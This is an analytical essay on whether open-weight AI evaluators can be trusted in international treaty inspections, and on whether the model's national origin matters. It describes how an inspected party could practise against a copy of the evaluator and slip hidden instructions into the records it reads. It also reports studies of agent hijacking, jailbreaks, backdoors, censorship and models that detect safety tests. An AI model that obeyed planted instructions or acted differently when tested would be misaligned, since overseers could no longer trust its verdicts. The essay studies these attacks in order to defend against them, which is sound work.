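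## Does a public evaluator let the inspected party prepare for it?

Yes, the inspected party can download the evaluator, run it on draft records and see its verdicts, as often as it likes and without anyone knowing. The states can reduce this advantage by keeping part of the inspection secret or unpredictable, but some ways of doing this sacrifice the openness that made a public model acceptable. Preparation matters most where a check requires judgement, and hardly at all where ordinary code can do it.

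### Practising on an identical copy

In the biological-weapons example, the developer's own staff write the notes that the evaluator reads. With a copy of the evaluator, they can find out beforehand how it will judge a given account of a skipped test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reviews research showing that people can systematically mislead the AI models now used as judges.

In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov and colleagues list among their design's limitations that adversaries could efficiently prepare misleading inputs for an open model offline. For this reason, they write, open models "may not be preferred", even though they may seem the intuitive choice. In practice, however, attestation requires an open model, so the same openness that helps the parties confirm which model ran also makes its verdict easier to manipulate.

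Rinberg and colleagues trust the model on ordinary inputs, but their threat model assumes that each party can probe an identical copy for as long as it likes and will try to influence the result if it can do so without being caught. They also point out that a misleading input rarely works on the first attempt. That would protect a model the developer could reach only during inspections, but with a public model, the developer can make unlimited attempts in private on its own copy.

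Cankaya makes the same point about the whole verification system. A state can build a replica, test its attacks there in secret, and use only the ones that work reliably. It would still have to get past every layer of the real system on every attempt, which is harder than misleading the evaluator alone.

### Why a larger sample doesn't solve it

The sampling formula assumes that each violating record in the sample gives the inspecting party an independent chance of catching the developer. That is reasonable when the evaluator's mistakes are accidental. But an input that misleads one copy of the evaluator misleads every copy, so the evaluator can miss all the violating records together.

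Suppose that 1% of a developer's records show a violation, and that two evaluators each miss 10% of violations on average. The first misses them at random. The second catches every violation it reads unless the developer has found a way to write records that it always accepts, and there is a 10% chance that the developer has.

| Records sampled | Chance of catching the developer, random misses | Chance of catching the developer, shared misses |
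|---|---|---|
| 300 | 93% | 86% |
| 600 | 99.6% | 89.8% |
| 3,000 | over 99.99% | 90.0% |

The inspecting party can get as close to certainty as it wants by reading more records if the misses are random, but it can never get above 90% if they are shared.

Even 90% is too optimistic for a developer that has practised against the evaluator, because the developer knows whether its method of evading it works. If the developer cheats only when the method works, the evaluator will catch almost none of its cheating. Yet the same evaluator might catch nearly every violation that the states' experts plant in ordinary mock records. To learn how the evaluator performs against a prepared opponent, each state would have to give a team of its own experts the weights and several months to defeat it.

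### Keeping the questions secret

The states could publish the weights but keep the questions secret until the inspection. Google has tried something similar with outside testers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of a small closed Gemini model inside a sealed machine. Singapore's AI Safety Institute supplied one set of questions, and AVERI, an American auditing institute, ran another. The testers could not see the model's weights. According to OpenMined's article on the software that ran the pilot, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the questions or the answers.

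The pilot addressed a different kind of preparation, in which a developer trains its model on the test questions. AVERI graded its own results, so the pilot did not test whether a developer could mislead a public evaluator. The pilot also depended on trust in Google. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that outsiders could not inspect some of Google's code, and that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI knowingly accepted the uninspected code, but a rival state probably would not. The extra computing cost was under 5% by Nvidia's figures, and most of the expense was in legal agreements and code review.

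Under a treaty, the inspected party wants to approve each question in advance so that nobody can ask about an encryption key. Secret questions would weaken that protection, but a developer that has seen all the questions can practise on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) uses the term "privacy problem" for cases like this, where one party needs information that the other wants to keep private.

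One of Rinberg and colleagues' example plans offers a partial solution. The sealed machine checks each question against a policy signed by both sides and rejects any that fall outside it. The inspected party knows the permitted subjects but not the questions. However, a language model does this check, so the inspecting party could practise getting forbidden questions past it.

The states could instead inspect and approve 5,000 questions together, then draw 100 at random on the day. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 would expose a particular violation, and the developer has found a way around 450 of those. The draw would still have about a 64% chance of including at least one of the other 50. Agreeing on 5,000 questions would take much longer than agreeing on 100, and the random draw would not help if the developer could write records that misled the evaluator on every question.

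### Drawing the evaluator at random

Rinberg and colleagues also suggest that the parties authorise several interchangeable models and let the sealed machine pick one at random. So that neither state has to trust the other's source of randomness, each chooses a secret number and shares a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers, and the sum determines the model.

Suppose the states have audited five models, and a developer has prepared records that mislead four of them. If the machine picks one model at random for the whole inspection, the developer escapes detection 80% of the time. If it picks again for each record and the sample contains ten violating records, the developer escapes only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Picking a model for each record therefore restores much of the value of a large sample, unless the records mislead all five models.

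Rinberg and colleagues argue that an input that confuses one model usually won't confuse another, but they report no measurements. This may not hold, because developers train their models on many of the same web pages and on one another's outputs. The states could test the claim by having their experts prepare records designed to mislead four of the models and then trying those records on the fifth.

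All five models remain open to inspection. The main drawbacks are that the states would have to audit five models instead of one and measure each one's error rate, and that the fifth-best public model may be much weaker than the best. A verdict would also depend partly on luck, and the losing side could argue that another model would have decided differently.

A stricter version runs all the models and releases a verdict only if they agree. An attacker would then need a single input that defeats every model. Cankaya cites *N-Variant Systems*, which applies the same design to ordinary programs. But the models would often disagree even without an attack, and that would block the verdict.

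### Judging the same records again later

In Cankaya's design, the inspecting party already holds hashes of the records, so it can ask for the originals at any later date and judge them with newer software. Cankaya accepts that a cheater may be able to fool any single method of analysis. But to be safe, the cheater would also have to anticipate what every later method will look for.

Suppose a developer's records are certain to mislead today's evaluator, but each year's new evaluator has a 20% chance of exposing them. After five years, the chance that at least one has exposed them is 67%. It would be lower if the new evaluators came from the same model family and shared its blind spots. The developer could also be required to keep the tested model, so that a later evaluator could try to elicit capabilities that earlier tests missed.

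This remedy gives up very little openness. The developer can download and study each new evaluator, but it can no longer change the records because the inspecting party has their hashes. It can only prepare explanations for an appeal. The states could apply the same principle without waiting years by judging each batch of records with a public model released after the developer handed over the hashes, but they would then have to audit new models quickly.

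The developer would have to protect its old secrets for as long as the treaty allows new checks. The larger drawback is the delay in finding mistakes. If an evaluator wrongly clears a dangerous model in 2027 and a check with a newer evaluator reveals the mistake in 2029, people may have been using the model for two years.

### Making a failed attempt expensive

A state that breaks a treaty secretly wants to stay undetected, so it can't attack the system as freely as an open enemy could. Cankaya uses a rule from work by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell: cheating doesn't pay if

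chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

If a state's loss from being caught would be ten times its gain from cheating, any chance of detection above 10% is enough to deter it. Practice on a public evaluator can make a state confident that its chance of being caught is close to zero, and then no realistic penalty would be large enough. A random draw or later checks would make the result less predictable, so the penalty would matter again.

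Penalties also require the inspecting party to show that the inspected party meant to mislead the evaluator. A strange passage in a record might be deliberate, or just a careless note. Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if a cheater can plausibly blame a malfunction, but that an agreement will collapse if the inspecting party treats every fault as a violation. Rinberg and colleagues suggest suing a party that has clearly tried to mislead the model, which is practical between companies but not between rival governments.

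The public log of failed appeals takes away almost no openness, but it records only attempts on the real system, so it misses a developer that practises privately on its own copy. The log becomes more useful if part of the real system is secret, because the developer then has to experiment on the real system, where others can see its failures.

Rinberg and colleagues propose adding secret filters to the evaluator. Each side puts its own filter in front of the evaluator to look for misleading inputs, and neither side can inspect the other's, so each needs to trust only its own. This would place a filter the developer can't inspect next to the developer's secrets, which MacArthur and colleagues' rules for nuclear instruments forbid. Rinberg and colleagues would limit the risk by giving the filters read-only access and letting them output only a few bits. A filter that can only raise an alarm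 also can't clear a guilty party by itself.

### A closed evaluator that one side trusts

A reader commenting on the online version of *Auditor in a box* suggested that the evaluator could be closed, so that the inspected party would have no copy to practise on. The reader argued that this might work as long as the inspecting party trusted the model. The reader also proposed that the sealed machine query the data centre directly, because a party that submits its own data can tamper with it.

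The comment also describes how a closed evaluator could leak secrets. Its owner could instruct it to check whether the developer uses a certain training method and falsely accuse the developer if so. The developer would win the appeal, but the other state would already have learned the answer. The reader thought this might be acceptable because only a few bits would leak. Five closed models from companies in five countries could also vote, with only the majority's verdict leaving the machine, so that three would have to collude to leak anything. If each had an independent 10% chance of secretly serving the same government, the chance that at least three did would be just under 1%.

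Voting would also make preparation harder, since a developer would have to mislead three of the five models without having seen any of them. But the inspected party would have to let five models it could not examine read its secrets. If the models wrongly reported a violation, it could not study the weights to find out why, and other countries could not check the verdict. A state might also steal the weights and practise on them while its rival still believed they were secret.

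### What would serve as the key

Cryptographers faced a similar choice between secrecy and openness. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key. Modern ciphers follow this principle. Anyone can study the method, and users keep secret only a short key, which they can replace if it leaks.

A public evaluator's weights and scaffold are like a published encryption method. The secret key could be the questions drawn on the day, the random choice of model or a private filter. When the states judge old records again, they can get the same effect by using an evaluator that did not exist when the developer wrote the records, because the developer could not have tested them against it.

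These are all much weaker than a cipher key. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, while a draw from five models has five. Someone who tries a million wrong keys on a good cipher learns almost nothing about the right one, but a record that misleads four evaluators may well mislead the fifth. Experts also spend years trying to break a cipher before governments rely on it, and nobody has shown that a language model can withstand years of such attacks.

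A closed evaluator would make the entire model the secret key, so Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't favour it. If the model leaked, the states would need months to choose and test another. They would do better to assume that the inspected party has the weights, and to keep secret only what they can change for every inspection.

### Which jobs are most exposed

Preparation helps least with checks that involve no judgement. Cankaya points out that whether a deployed model is on an approved list has an unambiguous answer, because ordinary code can compare the hashes. Code can also check that every required test has a score. Tests marked by a script are equally safe from attempts to mislead an evaluator, but a developer that knew the questions could still train its model on them.

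Narrow questions about recorded facts are more vulnerable to this kind of preparation. A misleading note might persuade the evaluator that test 14 ran on the released version, but the developer would also need machine records that agreed with the note, and the inspecting party would already hold hashes of those records. The more separate records a false claim has to match, the less the developer gains from knowing how the evaluator reads any one of them.

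The evaluator is most exposed when it makes open-ended judgements about text that the developer or its model wrote, such as whether a new model is safe enough for the approved list, whether a conversation shows forbidden use, or whether the developer made a serious effort to draw out its model's abilities. Often no other record could show that the evaluator's answer was wrong. Cankaya lists the resistance of AI inspectors to misleading inputs as an open problem, and asks whether that resistance will improve as fast as the models they inspect.

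A developer prepares for a public evaluator in order to be cleared, so a clearance is weaker evidence than an alarm. When an evaluator tries to elicit dangerous capabilities, for example, preparation may explain why a model failed a task, but not why it completed one. The states could accept a clearance for routine monitoring, but before a developer releases a powerful model, they should also have the evidence examined by human experts and by an evaluator selected only that day.

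## Does it still matter which country built the model?

The country that built the model matters less for an open-weight evaluator than for a closed one. Once a state runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the company that built it can no longer switch it off, change it or see the records it processes. But the company's training choices remain in the weights, and the company still decides whether to publish a newer version. The model's origin matters most when the country that built it is also the country under inspection.

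### What a download ends and what it leaves

Government testers already rely on this separation. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre downloaded the model's weights, ran them on its own cloud servers and never used the service run by the developer, Zhipu (now Z.ai). CAISI warned that tests on the developer's service might have had different results, especially for security.

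In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) put about 10,000 politically sensitive questions to QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba. The downloaded copy clearly refused only 13, while the version on Alibaba's chat website was much stricter. Some of the censorship in a Chinese chatbot therefore comes from the service, and a state that downloads the weights avoids that part.

A model's weights retain the refusals and slants that come from training, and they would also retain a backdoor. US officials fear that Chinese models contain backdoors for stealing users' data, but Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that nobody has established this with solid evidence.

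The builder also keeps control of the next version. If Moonshot AI stopped publishing weights, perhaps on Beijing's orders, states that had chosen a Kimi model would have to either keep using it as it became outdated or audit a different model family from scratch.

A model's licence terms still apply after it is downloaded. *TraceForge* (2026), a paper on generating training data for AI models, takes its examples from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, whose terms allow this use. States that wanted to adapt an evaluator, or train a successor on its answers, would need a licence that permits it.

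People may also distrust a model regardless of what experts find. Cursor, an American maker of coding software, drew criticism in March 2026 for building its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5, according to Albergotti. A government that made a similar choice for a treaty would have to defend it to its legislature, and the treaty would cover things far more dangerous than coding software.

### What government testers found in Chinese models

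NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises a September 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Its most important result for an evaluator concerns hijacking, in which an AI agent obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model in the test, were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and copied out login details. The inspected party writes the records that the evaluator reads, so it could add to a log a hidden instruction to report that every test took place.

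DeepSeek's models were also easier to jailbreak (to trick into answering requests they should refuse). R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. This weakness matters much less for an evaluator, which has to read dangerous material without refusing.

The third result was that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. iHLS, a security news site, reports that the test had 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, and that the pattern held in both English and Chinese. An evaluator under a treaty would not be answering questions about Chinese history, so the result matters only if the slant also affects how the model judges a developer's records.

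The testers' government had a stake in the results. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates" and showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. A Chinese inspectorate could reasonably want to run its own tests, and would want to run the same ones on American open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

Later results also suggest that the hijacking problem was specific to DeepSeek's models rather than Chinese models in general. In July 2026, CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, hiding them in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. It then used software that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American ones. The second test is closer to a treaty inspection, because an inspected party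 with a copy of the evaluator would also tailor its attacks.

The language of the records may also matter. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025, its answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, compared with 7% in English. A Chinese developer's records would be mostly in Chinese, so an evaluator that seemed neutral on English records might be less neutral on those.

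### Whether a political slant affects other work

Naseh and colleagues studied the downloaded weights of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. They collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but that three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and refused outright in the rest. In an inspection, a stock answer would be more dangerous than a refusal because a slanted verdict is harder to notice.

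But when the researchers asked R1 to summarise or translate documents on the same subjects, they found no sign of censorship. The documents were 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and 55 Wikipedia pages. This result is fairly reassuring because reading a developer's logs is closer to summarising a document than to answering a question about Tiananmen Square.

The American security company CrowdStrike found a possible effect on work with no political content. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), its researchers gave R1's raw weights 50 programming tasks, adding an irrelevant detail about who the code was for, such as a financial institution in Tibet. They tried 121 versions of this detail, including one that left it out, and sent every prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. An AI judge scored the code. On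 a sample of 85 programs that a human had also scored, the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

When the prompt contained no politically sensitive phrase, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time, close to the 16% that Lawfare gives for a Western open-source model. That rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. It had already planned the program in its reasoning before some of these refusals.

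The rise for Tibet is weaker evidence than it looks. CrowdStrike generated only 250 programs for each version of the phrase (50 tasks, five times each). If the phrases had no effect, two groups of that size would still differ by 8 points or more about 3% of the time, so three or four of the 120 phrases would differ that much from the baseline by chance. CrowdStrike calls the effect of several phrases statistically significant, but does not say whether it adjusted for the number of comparisons.

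The result also depends heavily on how the testers mark the code. *gersonkroiz's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, discusses an attempt to repeat the experiment with a separate marking scheme for each task. A commenter there concluded that DeepSeek's code was insecure about 85% of the time even without trigger words, and that the triggers might make it slightly worse.

If the effect is real, it is probably not deliberate. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that R1's code for the Islamic State was more flawed than its code for places like Tibet and Taiwan, so opposition to Beijing does not fully explain the pattern. CrowdStrike also thinks DeepSeek probably did not train its models to write insecure code. It suggests that training in the Chinese Communist Party's values may have led R1 to associate certain groups with bad qualities,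 which made its code for them worse.

An unintended bias could still distort an inspection if the name of a company or region made the evaluator more or less strict. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* describes a study in which DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin significantly more positively than Western models did. Although rating politicians is very different from reading test logs, both tasks require a judgement about a named party.

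### Attempts to train the traits out

In early 2025, the American AI search company Perplexity tried to remove R1's censorship. According to Naseh and colleagues, the company identified about 300 censored topics, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and used these to train R1 further. It published the result as R1 1776.

Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions to R1 1776 and found no censorship, but its answers may be less accurate than the original R1's. The researchers found a way to make the original answer too, then had two OpenAI models compare both models' answers to 600 of the questions. One judge rated the original more accurate in 58% of cases, and the other in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described a dissident as a student leader in the 1989 protests. If further training removes a political slant but makes a model more likely to invent facts,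 the model could become a worse evaluator.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. When its weights were rounded to 8 bits, the model refused ten groups of topics, most of them politically sensitive in China. At its original 16-bit precision, it refused none of them. Perplexity had evaluated the 16-bit version during development but was running the 8-bit version in its own service. It had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

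The memory limits of a sealed machine may force the states to round the evaluator's weights. Rounding them after the audit could bring back behaviour that further training had removed, so the states should audit the exact file whose hash goes into the agreement.

Further training can also make a trait harder to see without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models on a mixture of insecure code and examples of good behaviour. The models seemed well behaved in standard tests, but gave harmful or hostile answers more often when their instructions described them as coding assistants. The effect grew with the proportion of insecure code in the mixture, and it appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1 and in two American models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A retrained evaluator might similarly pass a test on Chinese politics and show its old slant only when its instructions resembled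 those of an inspection.

Researchers disagree about how often developers who build on Chinese models inherit such slants. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which counters foreign influence, found that these developers consistently struggled to remove the Chinese Communist Party's "information guidance". UnderReported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* compares three studies that found traces of Chinese controls in languages such as Japanese and Hindi, including in services built on Chinese models.

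The San Francisco company CTGT reached a more optimistic conclusion, according to Albergotti. It trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that, overall, the new model had not inherited the censorship. CTGT compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and a similar one that did not mention it, and used AI models from four American companies to judge the answers. The DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence that detention camps for Uyghurs existed, while the new model said the evidence showed that they did. But this was the company's own study of a single pair of models, and it did not establish why the censorship did not transfer.

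Both findings could be right, because a developer who starts from a model's weights inherits more of its behavior than a developer who only trains on its text. But text alone can be enough to pass on that behavior. CrowdStrike found the same pattern of insecure code, often in a more extreme form, in a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. When Naseh and colleagues deliberately added refusals to a student model's training text, the student censored 98.5% of test questions. The states would therefore need to know what the training text contained as well as which model wrote it.

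### Models with more than one nationality

It can be hard to assign a single nationality to a model such as the smaller R1 1776. Meta, an American company, built the base model, Llama 3.3. DeepSeek trained it on R1's answers, and Perplexity then retrained DeepSeek's version to remove the censorship. Composer 2 also has mixed origins, since an American company built it on a Chinese base model. A treaty that barred evaluators from a particular country would have to define origin, and whether it barred either of these models would depend on that definition.

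| Possible definition of origin | R1 1776 (70 billion parameters) | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The company that released the final model | United States | United States |
| The company that built the base model | United States | China |
| Every company whose model or training shaped it | United States and China | United States and China |

The first definition is easy to apply but also easy to evade, because a company in an acceptable country could make a few changes to a foreign model and release it under its own name. The second would treat R1 1776 as purely American, even though a Chinese company had trained it to censor. The third would catch both cases, but might leave hardly any capable models that either state could call foreign or domestic.

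Whether a teacher model has influenced a student depends on how influence is defined. *TraceForge* rewrites a strong teacher's reasoning in the style of the student's model family, keeping the content. In one variant, no text from Claude or OpenAI's models enters the training, and the paper concludes that the data is "on every count, the family's own". That conclusion would hold under a treaty that traced only text, but if the treaty traced ideas, verifiers would also have to establish where the content of the reasoning came from.

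The states would do better to leave nationality out of the treaty text and identify the evaluator by its hash and a declared lineage. The declaration would list the base model, any teacher models, and each round of further training with the company responsible for it. Either state could object to any entry before signing. The states could often check the base model, because light further training leaves most weights close to their original values. The list of teacher models would be much harder to check, because the weights contain no record of who wrote the training text.

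Few developers have to make such a declaration today. The Swedish agency warns that under the EU's AI Act, people could use a chatbot built on a Chinese model without knowing where the model came from.

### How governments treat foreign and open models

In early 2025, Taiwan and Australia barred their government agencies from using DeepSeek, citing security. Such bans make most sense for an online service, which sends official data to a foreign company. An offline copy doesn't do this, but Australia's order covers DeepSeek's products and applications as well as its web services. An Australian inspectorate might need an exemption to run even an offline copy.

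The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and to assess whether the use of rivals' AI could allow "malign foreign influence". Albergotti reports that in July 2026 the administration was still debating how to handle Chinese open models. According to CTGT's founder, officials worried most that widespread use of these models would gradually move American society towards Beijing's view of the world. This worry is a reason to keep a model out of schools and search engines, but it has little relevance to an evaluator that can give only a few agreed answers.

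Chinese regulation gives Beijing a different advantage. According to CrowdStrike, generative AI services must "adhere to core socialist values" and their providers must explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, so the Chinese government may know much more about how a Chinese model was made than any state that downloads it. States that follow President Xi's November 2026 call to use open-source AI would get the weights, but not necessarily that knowledge.

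Washington and Beijing have begun to discuss testing, but under the exchange of best practices that Treasury Secretary Bessent expected in November, each government would still test with its own tools. Two allies set a closer precedent for shared testing in July 2026, when UK AISI and CAISI evaluated Kimi K3 together and published one set of results. But neither country had developed Kimi K3, so neither had to let a rival evaluate a model it had built.

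### When origin should affect the choice

The best argument for ignoring a model's country of origin is that it poorly predicts the model's behavior. R1 and QwQ-32B both come from Chinese companies, yet QwQ-32B answered nearly all the questions that R1 censored. DeepSeek's agents were easy to hijack, while GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack. A state that can run a model can measure these properties directly instead of inferring them from where the developer is based.

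This argument works well when the evaluator only marks answers against a key. Suppose experts from both states have written the answer key for a biological-weapons test. They can mark several hundred mock answers by hand and compare their marks with the evaluator's to check whether the evaluator's marks favor one side. If both states allow a few experts into the secure room, they can also re-mark some of the real answers. The key largely determines the correct mark, so a Chinese model that marks accurately is as useful as an American one.

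The best argument for considering origin is that a government may be able to make the model lenient toward its own country's developers. It has a reason to do so if it expects the model to judge them, and if it has power over the company that builds the model, it can influence the training before anyone else sees the weights. Audits detect only some of the backdoors that researchers plant to test them, so other states can't rule out this interference by examining the weights.

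The possibility of a backdoor is a serious concern when the evaluator judges whether a developer made a real effort to draw out its model's abilities. That question has no answer key, so a lenient verdict caused by a backdoor would look like a reasonable opinion.

The danger of a biased evaluator depends on which side is under inspection. If the evaluator comes from the inspecting party's country, nobody has a motive to make it lenient. It might be too harsh, but the developer could appeal. The states could therefore agree that each inspection uses a public model from the inspecting side, which the inspected party could examine beforehand.

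Alternatively, the states could run one model from each country and clear a record only if both models do. A lenient backdoor in one model would then not be enough to hide a violation. However, this would cause more false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 5% of innocent records and their mistakes are unrelated, together they would flag nearly 10%, or about 29 in a sample of 300 instead of 15. The protection against backdoors would also be weaker if both models had learned from the same teacher model.

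### What a state could settle by testing

A state could settle most worries about visible slants by experiment. It could give the evaluator the same mock records in English and Chinese, or change only the developer's name, and compare the verdicts. With about 1,000 mock records for each of 120 names and phrases, it would have an 80% chance of detecting any one effect as large as the one CrowdStrike reported for Tibet, after allowing for the number of comparisons. Either government could easily afford the total of about 120,000 runs. It would have to repeat them for each new version of the evaluator, since the studies that UnderReported China compares found that behaviour varied with the version and the language.

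Refusals are also fairly easy to find. Rager and colleagues built a program that searches for topics a model won't discuss, using each one it finds to look for others. They tried it on Tulu-3-8B, whose developers had published its safety training data, and it found 31 of the 36 topics the model had learned to refuse. States could run a similar search on subjects that might come up in an inspection, such as military laboratories or named companies. The program doesn't show whether a refusal is deliberate, but an inspectorate would need to fix or replace the evaluator either way.

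The state can test the evaluator by having its own experts try to hijack it. If they succeed, the evaluator is clearly unsafe, but the rival's experts may succeed even if the state's experts fail.

Testing the current version of a model cannot show what its developer will do with the next one, and legislators who distrust the model's country of origin will not be persuaded by the results. A state could protect itself against an unacceptable new version by auditing models from several countries in advance, so that it has a replacement ready. Legislators' distrust is a political problem, and officials may find it easier to choose a slightly weaker model from a country that neither side considers a rival, such as Switzerland, though Switzerland's Apertus models are currently strong enough only for simple checks.

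Even good results in trials would leave some doubt, because models can behave differently when the input looks like a test. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports a measure of how often models recognised a test and adjusted their answers. Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, GLM 5.1 scored 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17%. Claude 4.5 Opus, an American model, had the highest score, at nearly 80%. The states could make trials more like real inspections by mixing mock records with known answers into the genuine ones, then checking the evaluator's verdicts on the mock records.
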